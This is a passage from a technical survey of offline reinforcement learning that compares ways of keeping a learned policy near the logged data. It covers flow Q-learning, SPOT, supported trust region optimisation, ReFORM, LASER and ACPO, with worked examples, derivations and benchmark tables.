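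In the two-mode example, FQL can copy β without penalty, so the penalty does not pull it towards the unseen action 0, unlike the squared error in TD3+BC. But the penalty does not rule that action out. Moving from −1 to 0 adds a penalty of α, compared with 4α for moving to the tested action +1, so an overestimated action in the gap is still easier to reach than a good action on the other side.

### Results of flow Q-learning

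Park and colleagues tested FQL on 73 tasks. Fifty of them come from OGBench, a newer benchmark of robot locomotion and manipulation, and use state inputs rather than camera images. The table gives average success rates on these 50 tasks, calculated from the paper's results for each group of five. FBRAC, IFQL and FAWAC are earlier methods that Park and colleagues rebuilt with flow policies.

| Method | How it obtains the policy | Success rate, % |
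|---|---|---|
| FQL | One-step policy that stays near the flow's actions | 44 |
| ReBRAC | Deterministic policy that stays near the logged actions | 31 |
| IFQL | Highest-value action among several flow samples | 30 |
| FBRAC | Gradients through every step of the flow | 29 |
| IQL | Weighted imitation with a Gaussian policy | 23 |
| FAWAC | Weighted imitation with a flow policy | 16 |

Each result averages eight seeds, and the evaluation points were fixed in advance. FQL led ReBRAC in all five groups of manipulation tasks, by 46% to 36% on average. Its results were less consistent in locomotion, where it scored 60% to ReBRAC's 0% when a four-legged robot had to move a ball, but only 9% to ReBRAC's 26% in the giant ant mazes. On D4RL, FQL led by 84 to 78 in the ant mazes and trailed by 52 to 59 on the robot hand.

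FQL and FAWAC use the same flow architecture, but FQL regularises with a Wasserstein distance, while FAWAC's weighted imitation implies a KL constraint. Park and colleagues attribute the performance gap between them to how each method extracts a policy from the Q-function, more than to the choice of divergence. Weighted imitation learns mainly from the few actions with large weights, while FQL follows the gradient of Q to actions that may not be in the data. The comparison with ReBRAC supports their view, because ReBRAC trails FQL by 13 points even though its squared error is also a squared Wasserstein-2 distance.

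FQL also has practical drawbacks. Training must run the flow's ten steps to compute each target for μ. The weight α also takes effort to tune, since the search covered values from 3 to 1,000 on most tasks and up to 30,000 on the robot hand.

Distillation may lose some of the flow's variety. In tests on two-dimensional toy data, *Q-Flow* (2026) found that FQL trained stably but often collapsed to thin lines or single points. *GoldenStart* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a conflict between distillation, which pulls the policy towards the flow's typical behaviour, and the Q-function, which pulls it towards the best action. Collapsing to the best action is optimal when the Q-function is right. It is riskier when the highest estimate is an error, since a policy that keeps several modes would take the bad action only some of the time.

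### Newer ways to limit the movement of actions

Several methods from 2026 keep FQL's idea but replace the one-step policy that imitates the flow. *DeFlow* keeps the flow itself and adds a learned correction to each action it generates. By the same pairing argument, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the corrected policy and the flow is at most the average squared size of the correction, so limiting the correction limits the distance.

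*Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) computes its penalty without running the flow. The loss compares the direction of the straight line from the noise to the policy's action with the directions the flow predicts along that line. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is at most e^(2L) times this loss, where L limits how sharply the predicted direction changes from point to point. The factor is 7.4 at L = 1 but about 400 at L = 3. Flows are most useful for data with well-separated modes, but such data need sharp changes of direction, so the guarantee is likely to be weakest for them.

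A method can use optimal transport without penalising distance between actions. One example is partial policy learning, a 2024 method that Zhu and colleagues also cover. Its motivating constraint lets the policy give a state-action pair up to w times its probability in the data, which limits a density ratio, as BRAC's relaxed divergences do. The transport cost is the negative Q-value. Training is still adversarial, because the method trains a potential function against the policy.

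*Learning Multimodal One-step Flow Policy via Value-weighted Optimal Transport* (2026) points out that if a transport plan must use every sampled reference action equally, the average value of those actions is fixed whatever the transport cost. The paper therefore weights the reference actions by a softmax of their values before matching them to noise. This weighting is close to the reweighting β · exp(Q/α) that solves the KL problem, so the method chooses among actions with KL-style weights and generates them by transport.

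*Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drops the penalty. Its algorithm draws five actions from a cloned policy and moves them a fixed number of steps along the Q-function's gradient, averaged over neighbouring actions. At test time, the agent executes the action with the highest Q-value. If the slope of Q never exceeds c, each step of size h moves an action by at most hc, so after K steps the Wasserstein-2 distance from the clone is at most Khc. Xu and colleagues prove a similar bound for MMD. Both bounds are loosest where the Q-function is steepest, which may be where it is least accurate.

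The number of steps can be changed after training. With zero steps, the agent takes the best of the cloned actions, which Xu and colleagues recommend when the Q-function extrapolates badly. With more steps, it can leave the support of the data, as the *ReFORM* proof suggests any Wasserstein limit would allow. Xu and colleagues present this as an advantage. In their toy task, all the data come from regions of mediocre reward, and their method finds better actions than either FQL or the best of 20 cloned samples. To do so, it needs a learned reward function that still increases toward better actions outside the data.

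## SPOT and ReFORM: constraining support directly

A policy can leave the support of the data even when there is a limit on how far its actions move. Since 2022, several methods have constrained the policy to the support directly. Some penalise an action according to its estimated density under the behaviour policy β. Others restrict the policy to actions that a generative model of the data can produce.

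### SPOT's penalty on density

BEAR used MMD to approximate a support constraint. In *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jialong Wu and colleagues (2022) argued that divergences are badly suited to this. An action is in the support if its density under β exceeds a threshold ε, whereas a divergence compares whole distributions. The two criteria can therefore give very different results, as they did for the three policies in the first section.

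Their algorithm, SPOT (supported policy optimisation), builds on TD3, so the policy outputs a single action π(s). The exact constraint would be log β(π(s)|s) > log ε in every state. A continuous problem has infinitely many states, so SPOT constrains only the average over the dataset's states. With the limit turned into a penalty, the policy maximises

E[ Q(s, π(s)) + λ log β(π(s)|s) ]

Averaging only partly preserves the original aim. If a policy's actions have a log density of 2 in half of the states and −6 in the other half, the average of −2 meets a lower limit of −3, even though half of the actions violate that limit.

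### How the penalty differs from KL

The KL divergence has two parts:

KL(π, β) = E[ −log β(a|s) ] − H(π)

SPOT keeps the log β term and drops the entropy H(π), so its objective does not favour randomness in the policy. If the policy could take any form, the optimal one would put all its probability on the action with the highest Q + λ log β.

In the first section's example, β takes action 0, worth 0, with probability 0.9 and action 1, worth 1, with probability 0.1. Under SPOT's penalty, the policy always takes action 1 if λ is below 1/log 9, or 0.455, and always takes action 0 if λ is higher. A KL penalty with α = 1 gives action 1 a probability of 0.23. With λ = 1, SPOT's policy never takes action 1, so it is more conservative than the data. Both penalties exclude the untested action 1.1 as long as β is known exactly.

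The entropy matters less than this suggests for the policies that SPOT trains. A deterministic policy has an infinite KL divergence from any continuous density, so the penalty is usable only without the entropy term. If a Gaussian policy has a fixed width, its entropy is constant, so KL and SPOT's penalty have the same gradient with respect to the policy's mean.

With a Gaussian clone of mean m(s) and standard deviation σ(s), SPOT's penalty for a one-dimensional action is, apart from a term that does not depend on the policy,

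λ (π(s) − m(s))² / (2σ(s)²)

This is the squared error of TD3+BC divided by the local variance, so the penalty is heavy where the data are consistent and light where they vary. The ReDS maze requires a heavy penalty in its corridors and a light one in its rooms.

### SPOT's density model and results

SPOT estimates log β with a conditional variational autoencoder, the type of model that BRAC+ used to bound the KL divergence. It trains the autoencoder first, then freezes it. SPOT uses the standard lower bound on log β(a|s) as its estimate, so it tends to underestimate the density. Averaging more samples tightens the bound, but Wu and colleagues found no improvement from using 5 or 10 samples instead of one.

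The SPOT paper also compared methods at equal constraint strength, measured by the 5th percentile of log β over the policy's actions. SPOT achieved the highest return at nearly every strength, ahead of BCQ, BEAR, TD3+BC and behaviour cloning. However, the measure favours SPOT because log β comes from the same autoencoder whose density SPOT is trained to raise. BEAR satisfied only a loose constraint and was unstable, with scores near zero in several Walker2d settings.

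The ablations compare versions of SPOT on D4RL. The table averages scores separately over nine Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d datasets and six AntMaze datasets.

| Version | Simulated robots | Ant mazes |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT | 85.9 | 59.9 |
| Gaussian instead of autoencoder | 80.2 | 49.3 |
| Stochastic policy, no entropy term | 80.3 | 25.8 |
| Stochastic policy with entropy term | 77.2 | 32.9 |

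The last version is the closest to a KL penalty, and would be one if it weighted entropy and log density equally. Adding the entropy term lowers the score on the robot tasks and raises it on the maze tasks. Both stochastic versions score lower than the deterministic one, so the base algorithm matters more than the entropy term. Wu and colleagues report that without the term, the stochastic policy soon became almost deterministic, as the calculation above predicts. They attribute TD3's advantage partly to the noise it adds to the actions in the critic's targets.

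Even with a Gaussian, SPOT averages 49.3 in the ant mazes, while Tarasov and colleagues got 27.9 from a tuned TD3+BC. The two penalties differ mainly in the division by σ(s)², so varying the weight by state may help in these mazes. The implementations also differ, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Supported trust region optimisation

Weighted imitation methods such as AWR and AWAC reweight β by exp(A/λ), where A is the advantage. Every round starts again from β, so the policy never gets further from β than a single reweighting allows. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start each round from the current policy instead:

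π_next(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(A(s, a)/λ)

The exponential factor is always positive, so an action has zero probability after a round only if it had zero probability before. If the first policy is β, all later policies have the same support as β, but their probabilities can move far from β's, depending on the action values. In the example above with λ = 1, the probability of action 1 is 0.23 after one round, 0.45 after two and 0.94 after five.

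With fixed Q-values, n rounds give exactly the KL solution at a weight of λ/n. The method (STR) therefore reaches the same limit as a KL penalty with α approaching zero. Its advantage is that it takes small steps and re-estimates the Q-function after each one.

STR imitates the logged actions, weighting each by the ratio π(a|s)/β(a|s) as well as by the exponential. If the policy has drifted to actions outside the support, those actions don't affect the update, because they never appear in the data. To compute the ratio, STR estimates β with a Gaussian policy trained by behaviour cloning.

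Mao and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first assumes finitely many states and actions, unlimited data and an exact Q-function. Under these assumptions, no Q-value falls in any round, and at least one rises in every round until the policy is the best one within the support.

The second guarantee allows for errors in the Q-function, but it only limits how much the return J can fall in one round:

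J(π_next) − J(π) ≥ V E[ KL(π_next, π) ] / ((1 − γ)h) − 2h (γm + √(Ce)) / (1 − γ)²

Here V is the largest possible value, and h is the step size, with h/V in place of 1/λ. The largest average advantage of the new policy in any state is m, and e combines sampling and approximation error. The formula leaves out a term that vanishes with enough rounds of policy evaluation. The proof assumes that the network can nearly represent each Bellman update, and that no state-action pair is more than C times as probable under the policy as in the data.

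Mao and colleagues consider the second assumption very likely to hold because the supports are equal. However, equal support does not limit the size of C. If the policy always takes an action that β takes one time in a thousand, C is about 1,000 even if the state is equally common under both. In a continuous problem, the ratio has no upper bound as the policy narrows.

The guarantee is also numerically weak. With h = 0.001, a step changes no probability by more than about 0.1% of its value. For that step size, with rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a million transitions, the sampling part of e is 0.44 times a logarithm that grows with the number of functions the network can represent. Even if that logarithm is only 10 and C is 1, the error term allows a loss of 42 in a return that cannot exceed 100.

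The experiments are more encouraging. When Mao and colleagues trained every round to convergence, STR improved almost steadily, while AWAC's return dropped sharply in some rounds on Walker2d and Hopper. STR averaged 77.5 across 15 robot datasets, compared with 65.0 for AWAC, and 71.7 in the ant mazes, compared with 22.0. They also varied λ for both methods on three robot datasets, and STR scored higher at every value, so weakening AWAC's constraint did not make it match STR within the range they tried.

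### A penalty that is flat inside the support

SPOT still prefers frequent actions to rare ones within the support. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows this in a gridworld with two moves, right and down, and a single correct path. The behaviour policy takes the correct move less often as it nears the goal. The policy trained with BRAC's KL penalty showed the same decline. SPOT's policy did well while the correct move was common but failed once it became rare, as would be expected if it made an all-or-nothing choice between the moves. But a smaller regularisation weight could also help here, because both moves are in the data.

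The paper's own algorithm, OSC (only support constraint), gives every action in the support the same bonus:

E[ Q(s, a) + λ · 1( log β(a|s) > log ε ) ]

The function 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, with exact densities and ε = 0.05, OSC always takes action 1 when λ is above 1. The weight λ has no upper limit because a larger bonus changes nothing inside the support. In tests on Walker2d, large values of λ performed about equally well, but the choice of ε mattered.

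A step function provides no useful gradient for training, so OSC replaces it with a steep sigmoid. It also estimates the density with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from logged actions. OSC uses the model's error in predicting the noise as a proxy for −log β.

The next table compares the three methods with earlier ones on D4RL. TD3+BC and ReBRAC both penalise squared error, and IQL uses weighted imitation.

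| Data | TD3+BC | IQL | ReBRAC | SPOT | STR | OSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, medium | 63.8 | 64.0 | 83.4 | 76.9 | 79.7 | 85.1 |
| Robots, medium-replay | 62.4 | 70.9 | 75.5 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
| Robots, medium-expert | 99.6 | 95.9 | 106.6 | 99.4 | 105.7 | 104.7 |
| Ant mazes | 20.0 | 65.4 | 75.3 | 59.9 | 71.7 | 62.4 |

On medium and medium-replay data, all three support methods clearly beat TD3+BC and IQL. This fits the argument that a distribution constraint does most harm when the common actions are mediocre. But ReBRAC weakens the case for support constraints, because it uses a distribution constraint and still scores higher than all three support methods on medium-expert data and in the mazes. Its lead may come from its deeper networks and layer normalisation, so a fairer test would add a support penalty to the same networks.

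### ReFORM's two propositions

As the first section explained, Zhang and colleagues proved in *ReFORM* that a KL limit is sufficient but not necessary to keep a policy in the support, and that a Wasserstein-2 limit does not ensure it. Their Gaussian example for the KL limit has the whole line as its support, but the limit is not necessary on a bounded support either. If β is uniform between −1 and 1 and the policy is uniform on an interval of width w within that range, the policy stays in the support, but its KL divergence from β is log(2/w), which grows without bound as w shrinks.

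The proof that a Wasserstein-2 limit does not keep a policy within the support used a very short move across the support's edge, but the limit also permits long moves if they are rare. Suppose a policy copies β except that, with probability δ, it takes an untested action at most a distance d from every action β takes. Its squared Wasserstein-2 distance from β is at most δd², so a limit of 0.1 on the unsquared distance permits an action one unit outside the data 1% of the time. The same policy's squared MMD from β is at most 2δ² with a Gaussian kernel, so an MMD limit does not keep the policy within the support either.

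### Changing the noise instead of the action

ReFORM avoids both problems by changing only the input to its model of the data. It first trains a flow policy to clone the data, as flow Q-learning does, but draws the noise z uniformly from a ball instead of from a Gaussian. Every point in the ball maps to an action the clone can produce, so a policy that selects points in the ball can concentrate on rare actions but cannot produce any action that the clone could not.

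A second flow, the noise generator, selects the points. It starts from a uniformly random point in the ball and moves it in ten steps along a learned direction field. The only training objective is to raise the Q-value of the resulting action, so there is no penalty weight. If a step would take the point outside the ball, ReFORM removes the outward part of the step. Let z be the current point, u the proposed step and n the unit vector pointing from the centre to z + u. The corrected point is

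z + u − (u·n)n = (z·n)n

The two sides are equal because z + u lies along n. The right side has length at most |z|, so the point stays in the ball.

Bounded noise was essential, because with unbounded Gaussian noise for both flows, the policy chose out-of-distribution actions and learned nothing. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping the clone's Gaussian noise but restricting the generator to a ball containing 10% to 90% of that noise's probability mass. The results depended heavily on the percentage, which acts much like a penalty weight. Varying the radius of the uniform ball between a quarter and four times its default made no significant difference, because the clone learns to map the whole ball onto the data whatever its radius.

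### ReFORM's results

Zhang and colleagues used four OGBench environments: a large ant maze, moving one cube, moving two cubes, and a scene with several objects. Each has five tasks and two datasets, giving 40 settings. The clean dataset comes from an expert and the noisy one from a highly suboptimal, noisy policy. The researchers ran three seeds per setting and scaled the scores by the lowest and highest returns of any algorithm.

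ReFORM kept the same hyperparameters throughout. Flow Q-learning (FQL) ran with the weight that Park and colleagues tuned for each environment on clean data, and with a tenth and ten times that weight. Like ReFORM, the earlier method DSRL changes the noise of a generative policy, but it uses a Gaussian noise policy and a tuned bound. The table averages the paper's scores over 20 settings per column.

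| Method | Clean data | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| ReFORM | 83 | 78 |
| DSRL | 70 | 36 |
| FQL, tuned weight | 66 | 33 |
| FQL, a tenth of that weight | 26 | 70 |
| FQL, ten times that weight | 35 | 7 |
| IFQL, best of several clone samples | 28 | 39 |

The best weight for FQL depends strongly on data quality, as expected from the argument against distribution constraints. The noisy column overstates ReFORM's advantage because nobody tuned the baselines for noisy data. Choosing the better FQL weight for each column reduces ReFORM's lead on noisy data from 45 points to 8. On the noisy scene tasks, FQL with the small weight beats ReFORM 95 to 80.

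ReFORM also does not always score highest on clean data. In the clean ant maze it scores 71, compared with 82 for DSRL and 78 for tuned FQL. Zhang and colleagues note that ReFORM learns more slowly from expert data because nothing keeps it close to the expert. On D4RL, with the same settings, it averages 81 in the ant mazes, compared with 84 for tuned FQL, and 62 on six robot-hand datasets, compared with 60 for FQL. ReFORM takes about twice as long to train as FQL, but it does not require a search for a weight.

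### LASER and the return of a KL penalty

In *LASER*, from October 2026, Zhang and colleagues keep the clone and the ball but change how the noise policy learns. They identify a flaw in ReFORM's correction, which they call static flow. Suppose the ball has radius 1 and a point lies 0.5 from the centre. An outward step of 0.4 takes it to 0.9. A step of 0.6 would take it to 1.1, so the correction cancels the whole step and the point stays at 0.5. Points can therefore fail to reach the edge of the ball even when the best actions correspond to points there. The flaw also has an unintended benefit, because it keeps the noise from collapsing to a single point.

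LASER replaces this accident with the explicit entropy reward that the first section described in the wall task. The noise policy maximises E[Q] + αH, where H is the entropy of the noise, so the best distribution over the ball is proportional to exp(Q/α).

That makes LASER, in its default form, a KL-regularised method. Maximising entropy over the ball is the same as minimising the KL divergence from uniform noise. The clone turns uniform noise into its own action distribution, and a KL divergence does not change when an invertible map transforms both distributions. An exact flow is invertible, so LASER's best policy in terms of actions is

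π(a|s) ∝ β̂(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α)

where β̂ is the clone. This is the KL solution from the first section. QAM, one of LASER's baselines, fine-tunes a flow towards the same formula, but from unbounded Gaussian noise. LASER's lead over QAM therefore cannot come from a different form of penalty, at least in theory.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They drew the clone's noise from a different density over the same ball but still measured the entropy against uniform noise, which breaks the equivalence with KL. Final success rates were comparable on the one task they tried, so matching β exactly may not matter much there.

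LASER trains the noise policy by adjoint matching, which computes a target direction for each step by working backwards from the Q-function's gradient. This avoided differentiating through the whole flow and ran 3.6 times as fast. On the same 40 tasks and datasets as ReFORM, LASER came within 5% of the best success rate on 34 and reached 100% on 13. It outperformed ReFORM, QAM, FQL and DSRL overall.

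Its weight α was fixed at 0.1 for every task, and values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave comparable results in the ablation. A fixed weight may work partly because LASER divides the Q-function's gradients by their average size, so the scale of the rewards no longer matters. The number of actions planned at once and the pessimism of the critic were still tuned by environment and dataset for all methods.

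So adding what amounts to a KL penalty improved on a pure support constraint. ReFORM had no such penalty, apart from the accidental one.

### When the estimated support is wrong

All these methods depend on which actions β takes, and a finite dataset doesn't fully determine this. Suppose 500 transitions come from states similar enough to be treated as one. An action that β takes one time in a thousand has a 61% chance of not appearing among them. If it doesn't appear, no estimator can distinguish it from an action that β never takes, so whether it is treated as part of β's support depends on the model's assumptions.

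The single Gaussian clone in the first section's example illustrates the effect of a poor model. Its log density is 4.44 lower at action 1 than at action 0, and another 1.06 lower at the untested action 1.1, which the Q-function wrongly values at 2. SPOT takes action 1.1 if λ is below 0.364 and action 0 if λ is above it. No value of λ makes SPOT take action 1, the best tested action. OSC can still select action 1, but only if its threshold falls within the 1.06 gap between the log densities of actions 1 and 1.1.

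OSC's ablations confirm this sensitivity. Its penalty did poorly on many datasets when an autoencoder replaced the diffusion model, because a small error in density near the threshold switches the whole bonus on or off. SPOT's penalty changes gradually, so it is less affected by such errors, though it also usually improved with the diffusion model.

STR appears to be less sensitive to the choice of density model. Replacing its Gaussian with an autoencoder changed little except on Hopper's random data, where the autoencoder did worse. This is probably because STR evaluates the density only at logged actions. SPOT and OSC evaluate it at the policy's actions, where the density model may be extrapolating, as the Q-function does.

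For ReFORM and LASER, the support is the set of actions the clone can generate, so the policy inherits the clone's errors, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in both papers. ReFORM also trains a one-step network to imitate the flow and uses that network in the critic's targets. This adds another source of error, because ReFORM's proof covers only the flow.

A more basic problem arises when the data have separate modes. The flow's output changes continuously with the noise, and a continuous function maps a ball to a connected set. If β takes only the actions −1 and +1, a flow that reaches both must also produce every action in between, including 0, for some noise values. In a good clone, those noise values occupy a tiny part of the ball, so ordinary sampling almost never draws them.

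A noise generator trained only to maximise Q can pick actions that the clone rarely produces every time. If the Q-function overestimates action 0, ReFORM's guarantee does not help, because 0 is within the clone's support, and its objective does not penalise always choosing 0. LASER's entropy reward offers some protection. If the noise values that lead to actions near 0 fill a thousandth of the ball, always choosing them lowers the entropy by at least log 1,000, a penalty of 6.91α.

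## ACPO: support and KL constraints as settings of one parameter

LASER used a clone to keep the policy within the clone's support, and added a KL penalty. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts both kinds of constraint into one formula. Varying a single parameter, λ, shifts the formula from what the paper calls a support constraint to a KL constraint and then to imitation. The paper's algorithm, ACPO (automatic constraint policy optimisation), adjusts λ during training.

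### One objective with two weights

ACPO's policy maximises

E[ Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) ] subject to E[ log β(a|s) ] ≥ ε

with both averages taken over the states in the dataset. The term with α rewards randomness, as in SAC, and the limit on log β is the one that SPOT uses. With λ as the multiplier of that limit, the objective in a single state is

E[ Q(a) + λ log β(a) − α log π(a) ]

The solution follows in the same way as for the KL penalty. Define

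π_λ(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) β(a)^(λ/α) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives Q + λ log β = α log π_λ + α log Z, so the objective equals

α log Z − α KL(π, π_λ)

The unique maximiser is therefore π_λ.

Regrouping the objective shows what λ does. For λ up to α, it equals

E[ Q(a) ] − λ KL(π, β) + (α − λ) H(π)

which is a KL penalty of weight λ with a bonus for entropy. At λ = α the bonus vanishes, leaving the ordinary KL solution. Above α, the KL penalty keeps the weight α, and SPOT's density penalty joins it with weight λ − α.

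In the first section's example, β takes action 0, worth 0, with probability 0.9 and action 1, worth 1, with probability 0.1. With α = 1 the formula gives these policies:

| λ | Label in the ACPO paper | Probability of action 1 | Average log β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Support constraint | 0.73 | −1.71 |
| 1 | KL constraint | 0.23 | −0.62 |
| 2 | Between KL and weighted imitation | 0.03 | −0.18 |

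At λ = 2, the policy takes the better action less often than it appears in the data. As λ grows further, the policy approaches one that always takes the most frequent action, rather than β. In this example the policy matches β at λ = 1.46, but only because the Q-values happen to allow it. Approaching β in general requires raising α and λ together.

### The missing β at λ = 0

When λ is 0, the factor β^(λ/α) equals 1, so the formula reduces to π ∝ exp(Q/α), which does not keep the policy within the support. If the Q-function wrongly values the untested action 1.1 at 2, the formula gives that action a probability of 0.67.

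The restriction comes from the way ACPO trains its policy. It maximises the weighted likelihood of the logged actions,

E[ w(s, a) log π(a|s) ], with w = exp(A/α) β^((λ − α)/α)

where A is the advantage. At λ = 0 the weight is exp(A/α)/β. An action that appears with probability β therefore contributes β · exp(A/α)/β, and its frequency cancels. An action that never appears contributes nothing. With a separate table entry for every action, the result is a softmax over the logged actions alone, which gives action 1 a probability of 0.73 and action 1.1 a probability of 0.

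This case comes from InAC, the in-sample actor-critic that Xiao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They write the policy as β · exp(Q/α − log β) and define the product as zero wherever β is zero, so the policy stays within the support of β. They also proved that repeated updates with this softmax converge in the tabular case, and that the result approaches the best policy within the support as α falls to zero.

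ACPO's actor is a neural network instead of a table. It outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, so its density is positive everywhere. A Gaussian fitted to actions 0 and 1 with weights 0.27 and 0.73 has mean 0.73 and standard deviation 0.44. Its density at the untested action 1.1 is 85% of that at action 1 and nearly three times that at action 0. A policy that could form two narrow peaks would put much less probability on untested actions.

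The leak affects the critic because, in both InAC and ACPO, the state value V(s) is an average of Q over actions drawn from the learned policy, and V(s′) enters the critic's targets. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the values may therefore bootstrap from out-of-distribution actions, especially early in training. They expect the problem to fade as the actor lowers the probability of those actions, but the shape of a Gaussian limits how far that probability can fall.

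The feedback loop is still weaker than in an ordinary actor-critic algorithm. An overestimate at action 1.1 raises V, but it does not draw the policy towards 1.1, because the actor's loss never evaluates Q there. The size of the increase in V depends on how much the Q-function can change between logged actions. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* bounds the difference between the estimates at a logged action and at an action a distance d away by a constant times √(d · m) + 2d, where m is the size of the smaller of the two state-action vectors. The bound assumes a very wide network. It shrinks slowly, since halving a small d lowers it by only about 30%, and it does not limit the error in the estimates themselves.

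The same paper distinguishes support constraints from sample constraints, under which the critic's targets use only actions in the dataset. IQL satisfies a sample constraint. ACPO at λ = 0 meets neither definition exactly, because its actor learns from dataset actions while its critic evaluates the actions the actor produces.

Dividing by β can also let a few unusual actions dominate a batch, and their Q-values may rest on very little data. If the behaviour clone is Gaussian, a logged action three standard deviations from the mean gets 90 times the weight of one at the mean with the same advantage.

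### InAC's experiments

Xiao and colleagues first tested InAC in a 13 × 13 gridworld with four rooms, initialising every value too high so that untested actions would look attractive. InAC reached the same policy as an oracle given the set of actions in the data. Plain Q-learning failed when actions were missing from the data, and IQL did poorly when bad actions dominated, probably because they lowered its expectile.

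Experiments on three small control problems with discrete actions compare InAC with AWAC, which has an implicit KL constraint. In the mixed datasets, 4% of the transitions come from a near-optimal agent and 96% from a randomly initialised one, so good actions are rare.

| Task | InAC | AWAC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Mountain Car | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

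A score of 1 matches a well-trained agent. InAC's lead over AWAC on two tasks fits the argument for support constraints, but AWAC did better on Lunar Lander. AWAC also ran with a single temperature, while InAC's was chosen from five. On D4RL's simulated robots, InAC significantly outperformed IQL on all four kinds of data in a sign test over 40 runs.

### How ACPO sets λ

After each batch, ACPO updates the multiplier by

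λ ← max( 0, λ − η ( E[ log β(a|s) ] − ε ) )

with a drawn from the current policy and β replaced by a Gaussian clone. When the policy's actions are less probable under the clone than the target ε requires, λ rises. When they are more probable than necessary, it falls. This works because the average log density never decreases as λ grows. Han and colleagues prove that its slope is the variance of log β under π_λ, divided by α.

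The user still has to choose the target ε, which largely determines λ. In the two-action example, ε = −1 leads to λ = 0.63 and ε = −0.2 leads to λ = 1.87. Any target below −1.71 leaves λ at zero. If the target is above log 0.9 ≈ −0.11, no policy can meet it, and λ would grow without bound.

On D4RL, Han and colleagues set the density target ε to −5 for Hopper, −0.7 for Walker2d, −0.2 for HalfCheetah and the ant mazes, and −1 for the kitchen tasks. On NeoRL2, their targets range from −0.5 to −10. Targets do not transfer between tasks because log density depends on the action's units and number of dimensions. For example, doubling the scale of a three-dimensional action lowers its log density by 2.08. ACPO therefore requires choosing a density target instead of a penalty weight, although Han and colleagues use one target for all of a robot's datasets.

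Han and colleagues plot λ over training on six datasets but do not list final values, so the results do not show which kinds of data lead to a support constraint and which to a KL constraint. They describe a common pattern in which λ rises early and then decays. They attribute the rise to the untrained critic, which they say pushes the actor towards out-of-distribution actions. But the actor fits only logged actions, so λ may rise early simply because the untrained policy's actions are improbable under the clone.

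The learning rate η also limits how far λ can change. On D4RL, λ starts at 0.1, equal to α, and η is 0.00001. If the average log density stays 1 above the target, λ reaches zero after 10,000 steps. If it stays 1 below, λ takes ten million steps to reach 100, the value that represents imitation in the ablation.

### Results on D4RL and NeoRL2

ACPO averaged 89.2 on nine robot datasets from D4RL, ahead of the diffusion method DTQL at 88.7 and SPOT at 85.9. In the ant mazes it averaged 72.0, behind two diffusion methods at 75.1 and 74.1. Han and colleagues attribute this gap to diffusion models' strength at long-range planning. However, ReBRAC, which they did not include, did as well as the diffusion methods there with a deterministic policy. ReBRAC relied on a higher discount factor in the mazes, whereas ACPO used 0.99 on every task, so the discount factor may matter as much as the type of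 policy.

NeoRL2 has smaller datasets from simulations of industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, with delays and outside disturbances. ACPO had the best score on four of seven datasets and a total of 512.2, compared with 448.6 for TD3+BC and 435.0 for plain behaviour cloning. About a third of the lead over TD3+BC comes from one task, blood-sugar control, where ACPO scored 94.9 with a standard deviation of 12.7 over three seeds. On a version of HalfCheetah with safety limits, ACPO scored 67.1, below the data's score of 73.6. Each NeoRL2 task has a single dataset here, so choosing ε by task meant choosing it by dataset.

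### Runs with λ fixed

Han and colleagues isolated the effect of λ by training ACPO with λ fixed at 0, α and 100, keeping the critic the same. The adaptive version did best on all six datasets, most clearly on those from NeoRL2.

The value of 100 approximates imitation poorly, because ordinary cloning weights all logged actions equally and this setting does not. On the robots α is 0.1, so the weight on each logged action includes β to the power 999. Unless the program caps the weights, an action whose density under β is 1% higher counts about 20,000 times as much.

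The other two settings each use a single strength. The KL version has a penalty weight of 0.1 on the robots and 0.5 on NeoRL2. The experiment did not vary these weights or include a fixed λ between 0 and α. The adaptive version may therefore perform better because λ changes during training, or only because it finds a better value than the three tested.

The theory also leaves open whether a support constraint is better than a KL constraint. Han and colleagues derive a lower bound on the learned policy's return in which one loss term is proportional to |λ − α|. That term is zero at the KL setting, so the bound gives no reason to prefer a support constraint. The bound also requires log β to be bounded for every action, so it does not cover actions outside the support.

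A last ablation replaced the Gaussian clone with an autoencoder. Results were similar on most of the nine robot datasets but worse on Walker2d's medium and medium-replay data, where the autoencoder assigned too high a density to logged actions with added noise, which weakened the constraint. SPOT, though, had done better with an autoencoder.

### Learning the strength of a simpler penalty

Other methods from 2026 adapt the strength of a penalty but not its form. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Li et al., 2026) adjusts the strength by differentiating through the policy's update. The paper reports an average improvement of 35% over its baseline with one configuration for 39 D4RL datasets, whereas ACPO's targets differ from task to task.

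*Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Choi and Hong, 2026) applies a similar idea to TD3+BC but trains two actors. One acts in the environment, and the other supplies the next actions for the critic's targets. For each actor, the algorithm (RAPO) makes a trial update, scores it on a fresh batch and changes the penalty's strength to improve the score. The first actor's score rises with estimated value and falls where the slope of the Q-function changes quickly. The second actor's score is higher when the targets stay stable.

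Both constraint strengths start from the same value. The acting policy ended up with the looser constraint on Hopper's medium and medium-replay data and on one medium ant maze. The two strengths stayed close to each other on Hopper's medium-expert data.

| Data | ACPO | TD3 with RAPO | ReBRAC | STR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, medium | 79.5 | 84.6 | 83.4 | 79.7 |
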